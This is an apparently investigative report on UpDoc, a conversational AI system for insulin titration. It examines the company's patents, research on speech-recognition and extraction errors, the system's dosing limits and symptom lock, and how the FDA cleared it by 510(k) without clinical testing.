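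The company was already describing the software's independence in two ways. According to Fox, it announced that its physician-supervised AI "autonomously manages chronic diseases". Vakili told Axios that the AI was "clinician directed", meaning that it followed a plan doctors and pharmacists had set in advance and brought humans back in whenever a patient entered a gray area. Both descriptions can be true if "autonomously" means only that nobody approves each dose, but a reader of the announcement could easily take it to mean more.

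UpDoc also used the Stanford results to promote the new platform, although the trial came before both the company and its use of language models. Fox relays the company's figures from "an eight-week trial of the company's RPI platform", along with the incorrect claim, also in Stanford's news release, that patients needed fewer doctor's visits. Vakili was more exact in the 2026 interview, saying the trial tested a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time".

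If UpDoc kept a similar dosing rule and patients still checked in daily, the trial is reasonable evidence of what frequent dose changes can do. But UpDoc replaced the part of the software that interprets what patients say, so the trial offers little evidence of how reliably the new version does that.

### What the patents describe

UpDoc's patents give the fullest public account of how a conversation could provide the inputs to a dosing rule. According to Justia's *Patents Assigned to UpDoc Inc*, Vakili and Nayak filed the main one, US12251242, on 26 October 2023, five weeks before their trial paper came out. The US patent office granted it on 18 March 2025. It covers a voice-based method for starting and titrating diabetes medications through multi-turn conversations.

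The process begins with the clinician's inputs, which configure both the clinical algorithm and the prompts for the conversation. Innolitics reviewed the patent and found that it describes setting up a large language model with "agenda prompts", intents and slot values. An agenda prompt presumably tells the model which topics to cover. The other two terms come from older voice assistants. An intent is what the speaker is trying to do, such as report a dose. A slot holds a piece of information the software needs before it can act on the intent, such as the number of units.

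Suppose a patient says, "I took twelve last night, but I skipped Sunday, and I got a bit shaky around three." With invented labels, the software might divide the sentence like this:

| What the patient said | Intent | Slot values |
|---|---|---|
| "I took twelve last night" | Report a dose | Amount: 12 units; date: yesterday |
| "I skipped Sunday" | Report a missed dose | Date: Sunday |
| "I got a bit shaky around three" | Report a symptom | Symptom: shakiness; time: 3 a.m. or 3 p.m.? |

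The last row is incomplete. Shakiness can be a sign of hypoglycemia, and an episode at three in the morning may be due to the basal insulin, so the software should ask the patient what happened. A language model is most useful here because it can identify the missing information and phrase the question naturally.

Once the language model has filled the slots, a clinical algorithm takes over, working only from the slot values and not the patient's wording. In the patent's examples, the algorithm takes the glucose and medication logs and evaluates glucose thresholds, adherence, hypoglycemia events and dose changes. It then passes its result to the conversational agent, which speaks it to the patient.

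The second granted patent, US12470655, uses a similar arrangement for phone calls. Vakili and Nayak filed it in September 2024, and the patent office granted it on 11 November 2025, while the FDA was reviewing UpDoc. An automated system calls the patient, extracts the variables that a protocol needs and passes them on as formatted data. The system can also update what the user sees in an app. Two more patent applications, published in 2025, extend the approach to other medications.

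The patents do not prove how the cleared product is built, because inventors can patent methods they never use and usually describe several variants to stop competitors from using any of them. Innolitics gives the same caution and considers the patents consistent with the FDA record, which describes conversation built around a fixed dosing calculation. UpDoc may also have changed the design between the first filing in 2023 and the clearance.

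### Mishearing the patient

If the product works roughly this way, the main danger is that the dosing rule receives wrong information. Besides misheard glucose readings, Innolitics lists a misunderstood meal, a missed symptom of hypoglycemia, a wrong unit and an incorrect record of whether the patient took the insulin.

Speech recognition can introduce such errors before the text reaches a language model. Developers usually measure its accuracy by word error rate, the share of words that the software gets wrong. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether that rate reflects danger to patients. Several of them work for Ufonia, a British company whose phone agent, built on a language model, calls people after cataract surgery. Commercial systems from Google and Deepgram had transcribed 21 of Ufonia's real calls and 21 mock primary care consultations. The researchers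 selected 298 patient utterances with errors in the transcript, and two ophthalmologists judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition.

Most of the errors made no difference to the ophthalmologists, and word error rate was poor at identifying the ones that did. The paper gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding", where one wrong word reverses the meaning. Measures that compare the meaning of two sentences did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The researchers left out every utterance that the software had transcribed perfectly, so their study shows what kinds of error matter but can't show how often they happen.

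A low word error rate is therefore weak reassurance for an insulin check-in, because the patient may say only a dozen words, two of which are numbers that determine the dose.

Speech-to-text products can get numbers wrong even in good conditions. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* tested products on surgical case reports read aloud by one speaker. One product transcribed a creatinine level of 0.57 as 9.57, which would make a normal kidney test look like a sign of kidney failure. Another transcribed hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, as hyperthyroidism, an overactive one. About 30 percent of the clinically significant errors involved laboratory results and other investigations.

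Conversation is harder to transcribe than dictation. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, the average word error rate over six interviews was 9.44 percent, or about 250 errors in an interview of average length. One patient, asked to spell "radio" backward as a test of concentration, did so correctly, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters, so a reader would have thought the patient had failed.

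Very short answers are another weak point. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, cites an evaluation in which Google and Amazon systems misrecognized sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90 percent of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. People often answer questions like "Did you take your insulin last night?" with these sounds. The review also found that systems misheard or invented filler words more often for Black speakers. Research cited in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) found that transcription errors disproportionately affect people with speech disorders or non-native accents. The Stanford trial's group of participants was small and narrow, so it offers little help in estimating how such patients would fare.

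The software can also make errors when it speaks. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, records synthetic voices dropping digits, adding spurious ones and swapping letters. One voice read "L I C" in a license number as "L 1 C". A single wrong digit can make a dose dangerous, although a phone app can also show the number on the screen.

In the same benchmark, one combination of speech recognizer, language model and synthetic voice authenticated the caller in 60 percent of conversations, and another did so in 92 percent. These figures count conversations that never finished properly as failures. Without those conversations, the rates were 73 and 94 percent. Because results vary this much with the components, an error rate measured on one voice agent can't be applied to UpDoc's.

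### Extracting the wrong facts

Even a perfect transcript has to be converted into structured data. Language models do some of this work very well and some of it badly. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) tested several models on posts written by patients. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of extracted facts that were right with the share of facts in the text that the model found, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The best model scored 0.969 on medication names. The models scored between 0.222 and 0.562 on how long the patient had been ill.

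The same problem is easier for an insulin app, which doesn't need a life history. It still has to determine whether a reading was taken before or after breakfast, and whether "last night" refers to the dose the patient has already logged.

Software often misses facts when a conversation contains many of them. In a small controlled pilot on doctor-patient dialogue, *A Proactive EMR Assistant for Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (2026), the software filled 114 of 140 fields correctly and raised 48 of 60 risk items. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) found that errors in clinical dictation correlated more strongly with the number of facts to extract (0.45) than with the length of the transcript (0.24). That is encouraging for UpDoc, because a daily check-in contains few facts. The same paper found systematic mismatches in temperature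 units, where the categories offered to the model differed from those in the reference answers. A developer can fix such an error once for everybody, but until then it affects every patient whose data passes through that field.

Language models can add information as well as omit it. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) had a model turn conversations into roughly 430 medical orders. In 11 cases, the description contained text that was not in the transcript, and the model produced an order for an email follow-up in one month from a conversation that contained only medication orders. The model left out the reason for the order in 13.3 percent of cases. In another case, it recorded that a blood test was needed to check white cells but omitted the count of 23,000 that had prompted the test.

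*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words. It tested a possible remedy in which models first rewrote or extracted the patient's account in a standard form, with instructions to keep every number and every symptom, including those the patient denied having. One model, OpenBioLLM, could not reliably produce the standard form. For insulin dosing, the difficult patients are those who never use the word "hypoglycemia" and say only that they felt funny and had some juice.

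### Safeguards

Developers have several ways to catch these errors, but there is little evidence that they work. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of Multimodal Conversational Agents for Health Data Registration* (Roman, Zanatta and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents for recording blood pressure at home. Patients typed to one and spoke to the other through Alexa. Both agents sorted what the patient said into intents and slots, checked each number against a plausible range and allowed a limited number of retries. The voice agent also read the value back and saved it only after the patient confirmed it.

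Eighteen people with hypertension in southern Brazil tried the voice agent, the text agent or an ordinary app, six in each group, in a single session of 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers saw hesitation or difficulty in three voice users, one text user and two app users. Users rated all three versions positively. The study measured how people felt about entering data and did not count errors, so it can't show how many mistakes the range checks or the read-back prevented.

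A range check would reject a glucose reading of 8.5 mg/dL, which probably means the patient's meter uses millimoles per litre, the unit common in Europe. It would accept both 62 and 162, because people with diabetes can have either, so it would miss one recorded as the other. Comparing a new reading with the patient's recent ones would help more, though glucose sometimes changes sharply, and the reading matters most on the days when it does.

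Read-back can catch a misheard number if the patient is listening, but someone who hears the same question every morning may say yes out of habit. Read-back also covers only what the software has recorded, so it can't reveal a symptom that the software failed to record. Asking every patient directly about signs of low glucose is safer than relying on the model to detect a passing remark.

Structured fields make some failures easy to detect. In the medical orders study, eight orders had a type outside the four permitted ones, and a simple check could reject all of them. The same check could flag a missing reason, but it would miss the invented follow-up email, which had a valid type and a sensible description.

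Software can take a reading directly from the meter, so the patient doesn't have to say it. In *Testing Optical Character Recognition of Home Blood Pressure Measurements, a Randomized Trial*, patients sent phone photos of their blood pressure monitors, and software read the display. It rejected 17.9 percent of the photos for poor quality and was 98.3 percent accurate on usable ones. Rejecting a photo is inconvenient for the patient but much safer than recording a wrong number. Patients sent almost as many photos as text messages, averaging 11.3 and 12 out of 14, respectively. A meter that transmits its readings would make photos unnecessary, but patients would still have to report a skipped injection or a fainting spell themselves.

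Ellis and colleagues also built a tool for testing such systems, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compares transcripts with what patients said and rates the clinical importance of the differences. Its ratings matched the two ophthalmologists' consensus in 90 percent of 50 test cases, while the doctors' own first ratings matched it in 94 and 80 percent. The tool needs a correct transcript for comparison, so a company can use it to test software before release or audit recorded calls, but not to stop an error during a live conversation.

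Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians were also still double-checking the system, because real-world use brings unknowns that a study doesn't.

### What UpDoc has not made public

The last public information about the models is the names given in January 2024. No public document identifies the current model or its version, or includes the prompts. Innolitics adds that the FDA record doesn't list the model settings or describe how UpDoc tests the language component. The record also doesn't specify whether every clinical action has to go through ordinary code or whether the model can start some actions itself.

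UpDoc has also not published an error rate for the conversation. A clinic considering the product can't look up how often the software records a wrong glucose value, misstates a dose or misses a symptom, or whether it does so more often for patients with strong accents. If 1,000 patients checked in every day and the software recorded one reading in a thousand wrongly, an average of one patient a day would have a wrong number in the dosing calculation.

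## The product as cleared: how a conversation becomes an insulin dose

The effect of a wrong reading on a patient depends on the rules that turn readings into doses. Two documents on the FDA's website outline those rules for UpDoc. The first is a summary, prepared by the company and attached to the clearance letter, that compares the product with d-Nav feature by feature. The second is the agency's own decision summary. Neither contains a dosing table, but they list the inputs to the calculation, the instructions it can produce, and the limits on how far and how fast a dose can change.

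### The parts of the system

The FDA clearance summary divides UpDoc into a website for clinicians, an app for patients and a cloud application that connects them.

Clinicians open the website, called the UpDoc Provider Portal, from within the patient's electronic health record. They use it to set up the treatment plan and review what the patient has reported. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the connection to the health record is mandatory and that about 90 percent of the work of building it is the same across health systems. Patients use the UpDoc Patient App on an iPhone or Android phone.

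The cloud application has two parts. Patients speak or type to the UpDoc Agent, also called the Conversation Service, which collects their glucose values, insulin use, meals and symptoms, and gives them their new instructions. The two documents contain little information about the other part, the Clinical Service, beyond its name. The indications for use place the dose calculation in the "cloud-based application", without specifying which part. The Clinical Service probably does it, and Innolitics reads the record that way, but this is an inference.

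d-Nav can recommend a dose on the phone itself, while UpDoc calculates in the cloud, so an UpDoc patient presumably needs an internet connection to get a new dose. The app displays the current instructions, and a patient who loses the connection could keep following those. The documents don't describe what the software does in that situation.

### From the plan to the instruction

The clinician first chooses one of four kinds of plan. A basal plan adjusts only long-acting insulin. A twice-daily mixed plan uses premixed insulin, which combines a slower and a faster type in one injection, so changing the dose changes both. A basal-bolus plan combines long-acting insulin with separate mealtime injections, and a bolus-only plan covers only mealtime insulin.

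The insulin itself comes next, from a list of 14. Four are long-acting (insulin glargine and insulin degludec, each in two concentrations). The rest are the older intermediate-acting insulin NPH, regular insulin, three rapid-acting insulins (aspart, glulisine and lispro) and five premixed products. d-Nav's list has 11 entries, but the totals aren't directly comparable because d-Nav lists brand names, and two of them, Lantus and Basaglar, are the same insulin at the same strength.

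The clinician also enters the starting dose, the maximum dose, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The plan ends with safety instructions for high glucose, non-emergency hypoglycemia and related symptoms.

This range is much wider than what the Stanford researchers tested, since their software adjusted only once-daily basal insulin. A patient may inject mealtime insulin three times a day, and its effect depends on what they eat. The trial provides no direct evidence of how well a conversational system handles mealtime dosing.

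At home, the patient can enter data by keypad, text chat or voice. A Bluetooth glucose meter or a continuous glucose monitor (a sensor worn on the body) can send readings directly, and the patient can always enter them manually. Each reading is labeled as fasting, before a meal or after a meal. The label matters because a reading of 170 mg/dL an hour after breakfast may need no response, while the same reading before breakfast would call for more basal insulin under most rules.

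Patients also report the insulin they actually took, the type and timing of their meals, and any symptoms. UpDoc does not count carbohydrates, although d-Nav offers a plan that does. Carbohydrate counting is one of the features UpDoc may add later under its pre-authorized change plan.

The cloud software then calculates the dose from the glucose readings, meals, symptoms and record of injections. The FDA decision summary mentions "the number of blood glucose readings used to calculate an average", so at least some of the rules use averages, but it doesn't give the number. The documents also list adherence as an input without explaining how a missed injection changes the dose.

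The software tells the patient what dose to take until the next adjustment is due. If the plan calls for it, the software can also tell the patient to eat something sweet, check their glucose, contact the clinic or seek medical attention. A patient who takes a different dose can record it, and the clinician can see the discrepancy.

The documents don't require a clinician to approve each new dose. The software sends it under the plan already in place, as d-Nav does. The portal keeps a dated history of instructions, readings, injections, meals, symptoms and changes to the plan, so a clinician can later reconstruct much of what led to a dose. But the listed records contain the values the software logged, not transcripts or recordings of the conversation. Any logging error would appear in the history too.

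### Limits on each change

The clearance summary puts UpDoc's dosing limits beside d-Nav's:

| | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | Fixed range, such as 80 to 130 mg/dL | Fixed range, such as 80 to 130 mg/dL |
| Size of a change | Depends on the distance from the target and the intensity of the plan | Proportional to the distance from the target |
| Largest single change | 20 percent up or down by default, unless the clinician specifies otherwise | 20 percent up or down, except that basal-bolus plans allow increases of under 30 percent |
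| Time between increases | 3 to 10 days, set by the clinician and depending on the insulin | At least a week |
| Decreases | Daily, with clinician review if they repeat | Daily |

The indications for use also list glucose targets among the things a clinician configures. This is consistent with a "fixed" range if the clinician sets the range as part of the plan and the software can't change it afterward.

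UpDoc can raise a dose more often than d-Nav. UpDoc's shortest interval between increases, three days, is close to the two to three days in the AACE rule that the Stanford trial used. It makes sense to tie the interval to the type of insulin, because long-acting insulins take several days to show their full effect on fasting glucose. Software that raised the dose too soon would be responding to readings from before the last increase had finished working.

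Four increases of 20 percent roughly double a dose, for example from 20 units to about 41. This takes 12 days at one increase every three days, four weeks at d-Nav's weekly pace, and 40 days at UpDoc's slowest pace. A patient whose readings stay high may well need the extra insulin, but the 20 percent limit alone does little to stop a dose from rising too far over several weeks.

The clinician sets a maximum dose for each patient. The software also seems to limit how high the clinician can set it, because the change plan lets UpDoc update "the maximum configurable insulin dose". That limit could catch the mistake if a clinician typed 200 instead of 20, but the documents don't give its value.

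The 20 percent limit in UpDoc is also a default that a clinician can change, which makes it a weaker protection than d-Nav's. A clinician may have good reason to raise it, since 20 percent of a small dose can be less than the 2 units that guidelines commonly recommend. The documents don't specify how high a clinician can set it.

UpDoc can lower the dose every day because low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose. Three consecutive cuts of 20 percent take a dose of 20 units down to about 10. Repeated low readings may mean that the patient has stopped eating because of an illness, or that their kidneys are clearing insulin more slowly. A dosing rule can lower the dose without identifying the cause, so UpDoc triggers a clinician review when decreases repeat. The summary doesn't specify how many decreases it takes, how soon the clinician must respond, or whether the software keeps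 cutting the dose in the meantime.

### Symptoms and the lock

Symptoms are the main clinical input that UpDoc uses and d-Nav does not. UpDoc records whether a symptom is present and checks the plan for an instruction. According to the clearance summary, it "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms".

When a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan names, the software follows the plan's instruction, which may be to change the dose or to lock the system and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't name the symptom, the software always locks and tells the patient to seek care. The stated purpose is to prevent the software from raising an insulin dose in someone who has just reported feeling unwell.

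A plan might respond to shakiness by advising the patient to eat something sweet and cutting the insulin dose by 10 percent. If a patient on the same plan reports chest pain, which the plan doesn't mention, the software stops adjusting insulin and tells the patient to get help. Stopping by default is sensible because no clinician could list every symptom in advance.

However, harmless complaints could also trigger a lock. Read literally, the rule would send a patient to seek medical attention for a sore knee if the clinician hadn't thought to include it. Patients who go through this a few times may stop mentioning symptoms. The documents also don't explain who lifts a lock or how much insulin the patient should take until then. Patients need to know what dose to take, because their glucose would rise without basal insulin.

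The statement that UpDoc doesn't interpret symptoms is most plausible when the patient picks a symptom from an on-screen list. In conversation, the software has to decide whether a vague remark reports a symptom and, if so, which one. The change plan mentions "system-recognized symptom definitions", with "hypoglycemia symptoms" as an example, so the software must match patients' reports to categories. This matching is interpretation in the ordinary sense, though it falls short of diagnosis.

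If the software doesn't recognize that the patient is describing shakiness but still records an unfamiliar symptom, it locks, and the patient loses some time. If it misses the remark completely, nothing triggers the lock, and the dose can go up as though the patient felt well.

### An illustrative calculation

The following plan is invented, because UpDoc has not published its dosing tables. A patient takes 20 units of basal insulin a day and has a fasting target of 80 to 130 mg/dL. Every three days the software averages the last three fasting readings and applies this rule:

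| Three-day average (mg/dL) | Change in daily dose |
|---|---|
| 80 to 130 | None |
| 131 to 180 | Add 2 units |
| Above 180 | Add 4 units |

A separate rule cuts the dose after any single reading below 70.

The patient's first three readings are 190, 186 and 194. They average 190, so the software raises the dose by 4 units to 24. This 20 percent increase is the most the default limit allows.

The higher dose works. Over the next three days the patient's true readings are 118, 124 and 121, which average 121, so the dose should stay at 24 units. But on the first morning the software records 218 instead of 118. That raises the average to (218 + 124 + 121) / 3, or 154, and the software tells the patient to take 26 units.

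The 20 percent limit doesn't stop this, because 2 units is only 8 percent of 24. No limit on the size of a change could stop it without also stopping correct increases of 2 units. Testing only the calculation would not reveal the problem.

For a patient on 10 units, the default limit would reduce this plan's 4-unit step, a 40 percent increase, to 2 units. The limit would also help if the clinician mistyped the plan as "add 40 units", provided the software applied the default to that entry. With the correct plan, even an absurd glucose value can't raise the dose by more than 4 units at a time.

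One unnecessary 2-unit increase is no larger than an ordinary titration step and probably wouldn't hurt this patient. A recurring error is a greater concern, for example if the software keeps mishearing how a person says "one". If one reading in every three is 100 mg/dL too high, the recorded average is 33 too high. The software would keep adding insulin until the true average fell to about 97, which is lower than necessary but still on target. If two readings in every three are wrong, the recorded average is 67 too high, and the increases would stop only when the true average reached about 63, which is hypoglycemia. The patient's safety would then depend on the one correct reading in three, which would probably be below 70 and trigger a dose cut.

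Recording a low reading as a high one is worse. Suppose the true readings are 62, 124 and 121. The 62 should lower the dose that day and prompt advice to eat something sweet. If the software records it as 162, the patient gets neither, the average becomes 136, and the dose goes up by 2 units at the end of the three days. The missed decrease also doesn't count toward the repeated decreases that prompt a clinician's review. One extra digit can defeat several safeguards because they all use the same recorded number.

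Some safeguards could act on the readings before the dosing rule uses them. Using the median, or middle value, of the three readings instead of the average would have left the dose unchanged in the first case, since the median of 218, 124 and 121 is 124. It would not have caught the low reading, which needs an immediate response. Innolitics's reconstruction of the product includes confirmations and safety checks between the conversation and the dosing rule, but the FDA documents don't describe any. The documents do show that patients can view their glucose history in the app, where someone who remembers measuring 118 might notice that the app recorded 218.

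### Who decides what

The clinician makes the treatment decisions, including whether the patient should use insulin and UpDoc at all, which insulin to take, the target, the size and timing of the steps, the maximum dose and the response to each named symptom. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that "instead of prescribing the insulin, I'm prescribing a treatment plan", which covers the next six to 12 months.

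This moves much of the clinician's judgment to the start of treatment. A dose that the patient injects in month five may follow from a rule the clinician chose in month one, when nobody knew how the patient's weight, diet or other illnesses would change. The clinician can revise the plan at any time, but has to check the portal or respond to an alert to know that it needs revising.

The fixed rules determine when and by how much the dose changes within the plan, when the system locks, and which safety instruction the patient receives.

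The FDA documents never mention a language model, so its role is harder to establish. If UpDoc's public description is accurate, the model selects the next question, interprets the patient's words and phrases the reply.

The model doesn't choose the rule or do the arithmetic, and in that sense DHInsights is right that it "isn't deciding whether to change an insulin dose". But in the example above, one recorded digit made the difference between 24 and 26 units.

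If the calculation gives 24 units and a language model rewrites the instruction in friendlier words, the reply must still give the dose as 24 units. It would be safest for ordinary software to insert the dose into a fixed sentence and show it on the screen. It is unclear from the documents whether UpDoc does this.

The patient decides what to report and whether to inject the recommended dose. UpDoc does not control a pen or pump, so the patient's decision is a check on its recommendations. Someone whose morning glucose has been on target for three days may well ask why the dose is rising. But many patients have little basis for judging whether 26 units is right, and an unnecessary change is harder to spot because frequent changes are normal under this kind of treatment.

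### In what sense UpDoc is an agent

The word "Agent" appears in the FDA documents only in the name of UpDoc's Conversation Service. The agency recorded a product name there and made no finding about how independently the software acts. The name is also slightly misleading, because it refers to the part that talks to patients, while a separate part, the Clinical Service, presumably changes their insulin.

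On 1 December 2025, three weeks before the clearance, the FDA defined agentic AI in a press release about new tools for its own staff. It described such systems as pursuing specific goals by "planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions", with built-in guidelines that include human oversight. This definition isn't a legal test for medical devices, but it is a reasonable standard for judging whether one is agentic.

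UpDoc's goal is to bring glucose into the target range. It collects a reading, calculates a dose, instructs the patient, and repeats this for months without a clinician approving each round. Vakili says it also calls and messages patients, so it can start a conversation without waiting for the patient to open the app. Humans oversee it through the plan and the review of repeated decreases.

It is less clear that the product plans or reasons, because the clinician plans the treatment and the dosing step is arithmetic. A language model may plan a conversation, for instance by asking about symptoms after a low reading, and may reason about what an unclear answer means. Innolitics considers the product agentic in that it can keep checking in and following up between visits. But Innolitics reads the clearance as supporting fixed tools and services, not a model that freely chooses its tools, makes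 diagnoses or revises the treatment strategy.

On this evidence, UpDoc is an agent in the limited sense of someone who carries out written orders. It acts repeatedly on a clinician's behalf and has some freedom in how it talks to the patient, but the record doesn't show that it has any in choosing the treatment. d-Nav had been running the same loop of reading, calculation and instruction since 2019, using a keypad instead of conversation. Its clearance summary calls it an aid to insulin management.

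Nothing in the FDA record indicates that UpDoc would work out for itself that a plan had stopped working and needed to change, though a doctor who hears "agent" might expect it to. If a patient reached the maximum dose and still woke up with a blood sugar of 170 mg/dL every morning, a colleague would ask whether the insulin had spoiled in a hot car, whether the patient had started taking steroids, or whether it was time for a different drug. UpDoc can tell the patient to contact the clinic if the plan contains a rule for that situation.

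## How the FDA reviewed it, September to December 2025

The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product 85 days later, on 23 December. The FDA database lists the application as a Traditional 510(k), the standard form, and shows that the agency did the review itself instead of using an outside reviewer. The two public documents from the review are a summary by UpDoc, dated four days before the clearance, and a six-page decision summary by FDA staff. Neither includes the test reports.

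### A dose calculator under a lung-function rule

The FDA files most types of device under a regulation that describes the type and sets its risk class, then under a three-letter product code that narrows the description. UpDoc and d-Nav share the code NDC, for drug dose calculators. That code falls under 21 CFR 868.1890, "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which describes a device that uses equations to calculate normal lung-function values. Insulin dosing was presumably placed under this regulation because a dose calculator also puts measurements into a formula and returns a number.

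The choice of regulation affects what a company has to prove. When the FDA creates a new device type through De Novo, it usually writes special controls, requirements that every later device of that type must meet. Innolitics points out that the lung-function regulation has no special controls. Reviewers could still ask UpDoc for data on speech or language errors, but no published rule for this device type requires a company to measure those errors or to monitor a language model after sale.

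Innolitics also found two other kinds of treatment software under the same regulation, so the category already extended well beyond the lungs before UpDoc. One calculates drug doses from a small number of blood samples, and the other supports decisions about resuscitating burn patients.

### The comparison with d-Nav

UpDoc had little trouble showing that it has the same intended use as d-Nav. Both are prescription products that calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets up the app, and the patient uses it at home. UpDoc's indications open with "medication management", a broader phrase that d-Nav's don't contain, but the next sentence narrows it to insulin instructions. The FDA decision summary marks the two as "Same".

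UpDoc also had to account for the differences in technology. UpDoc's summary, attached to the FDA clearance letter, gives some of these much more explanation than others:

| Difference from d-Nav | Safety explanation in UpDoc's summary |
|---|---|
| Patients can enter data by voice or chat | None specific to voice or chat |
| The software uses symptom reports and can lock | Prevents dose increases in patients with new symptoms |
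| The software can tell patients to eat something sweet or seek care | All instructions come from the clinician's plan |
| Doses can rise every 3 to 10 days, not weekly at most | None |
| The clinician can change the 20 percent limit | None |

After the first three sentences, there is a general statement that UpDoc tested these features to ensure the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

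Hygieia gave more reasons in its submission for d-Nav, which Innolitics reproduces. For example, d-Nav could calculate dose changes in the cloud, unlike its predicate. Hygieia argued that a changed dose applies only to the next similar injection, about 24 hours later, and that almost every phone would connect within that time. Doctors can read this argument even if they disagree with it. UpDoc published no comparable argument for using conversation, although its confidential application may contain one.

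The FDA's comparison table lists only one difference in device characteristics, which is the insulins that each product supports. It doesn't include voice and chat.

The faster dose increases are easier to defend on medical grounds than by comparison with d-Nav. They fit the AACE rule, but d-Nav never raises a dose that quickly, so its record isn't evidence that the faster pace is safe. d-Nav's own predicate, My Insulin Doser, did allow daily increases. It was a calculator from Dimensional Dosing Systems that ran on the web, a PC or a Palm Pilot.

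UpDoc's clearance depends on its similarity to a product that the FDA had itself cleared without clinical trial data.

### 510(k) or De Novo

Neither public document mentions a language model or uses the term "artificial intelligence". If the cleared version has a language model, as the company's statements suggest, the FDA had to decide whether conversation raises a different question of safety from typing on a keypad. If it does, the product is not eligible for 510(k) clearance and needs De Novo classification.

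The argument for a 510(k) is that voice is just another way to enter data for the dosing calculation. A glucose reading is the same kind of input whether the patient types it or says it, and people mistype numbers too. The clinician's plan and the limits on each change apply either way. Patients can also avoid the conversation by typing their readings or connecting a meter. On this view, reviewers only have to ask whether the system receives the right number, as they would for d-Nav. Innolitics, which makes its money preparing such applications, thinks this narrow, well-controlled use is probably why the FDA accepted a 510(k).

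The FDA had made the case for De Novo 13 months before the clearance. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for outside advisers, describes a device with generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) and a hypothetical predicate with the same intended use but no generative AI. The agency thought the new device would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. UpDoc and d-Nav closely match that pair.

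A keypad always records what the patient presses, but a language model may record the same sentence differently on different days, do worse with some accents, or change when its supplier updates it. Reviewers had no reason to ask about these problems for d-Nav. Comparing the model to a keypad works fairly well for a glucose value that the patient can check on the screen. It works badly for symptoms, because the model could miss a passing remark about feeling shaky, an error a keypad can't make. On safety alone, the case for De Novo is stronger.

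The agency's definition leaves room to dispute that conclusion. The briefing paper covers only devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc could argue that its language model is not integral, since fixed rules calculate the dose and patients can enter everything by hand. But the software differs from d-Nav mainly in its ability to hold a conversation.

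The government's later statements suggest that it took the narrower view. In September 2026, nine months after the clearance, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, wrote to MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. MedTech Dive's article also quotes Vakili and describes UpDoc as using agentic AI.

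This is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's claim to have the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. The most likely explanation seems to be that the FDA treats the language model as peripheral to a dose calculator, in which case both statements can be true. If so, a company could offer patients a product with a language model without the FDA counting it as a generative AI device. Alternatively, the spokesperson may have overlooked UpDoc, or the version cleared in December may have had no language model.

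The FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't settle the matter, because it is unconfirmed whether UpDoc is on it. One edition ends with decisions from 29 September 2025, which is too early to include UpDoc. Youn downloaded a later edition on 1 March 2026, with 1,430 devices and decisions up to the end of December. UpDoc's absence from that edition would be unsurprising. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the list isn't comprehensive, and staff compile it mainly from AI-related terms in public summaries and from device classifications. UpDoc's summary contains no AI terms, and its product code covers ordinary calculators.

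The agency also plans to explore ways of tagging devices that contain language models. It encourages companies to mention these models in their summaries, but UpDoc's summary doesn't mention one. The FDA warns that these summaries omit most of the information an application may contain, so reviewers may have seen much more about the model than the public has.

### What UpDoc tested

The clinical testing section of UpDoc's summary consists of one sentence: "No clinical testing was performed." The company tested its software under IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, and tested cybersecurity and human factors under FDA guidance.

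In its decision summary, the FDA assigned the software a "major level of concern" because wrong insulin recommendations could harm patients. d-Nav had the same rating. UpDoc had to document what the software should do, how its design meets those requirements, what could go wrong, and how it tested the software "across anticipated use scenarios". The reviewers found this acceptable but didn't publish the scenarios, so it isn't clear whether they included strong accents, background noise or ambiguous symptoms.

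Human factors testing checks whether typical users can do the tasks that safety depends on. The participants in UpDoc's testing were clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience with technology. The FDA concluded that they could use the product without errors that might compromise safety or treatment. The decision summary doesn't report how many people took part, what they had to do or how often they struggled.

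A study like this can show that patients misunderstand a lock message or can't find their current dose. It is much less useful for finding rare recording errors. To be 95 percent confident that the software gets fewer than one check-in in 1,000 wrong, a tester would need about 3,000 check-ins in a row without a mistake. A company could run that many using recorded speech instead of patients, but neither document reports such a test.

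The Stanford trial doesn't appear in either document. UpDoc had good reason not to rely on it, since the trial tested different software and covered only basal insulin. But without it, the public review record contains no data on how people's glucose changes when they use a conversational system.

### How this compares with other AI devices

Clearance without a clinical trial is normal for AI devices. The most recent count is in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures that Shroff reported. It covers every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorized up to 5 December 2025, so it doesn't include UpDoc, which the FDA cleared 18 days later.

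Of the 34 devices that could be linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival or the ability to do daily activities. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and most measured how accurately a device detected something. Only three trials concerned treatment, which is what UpDoc does.

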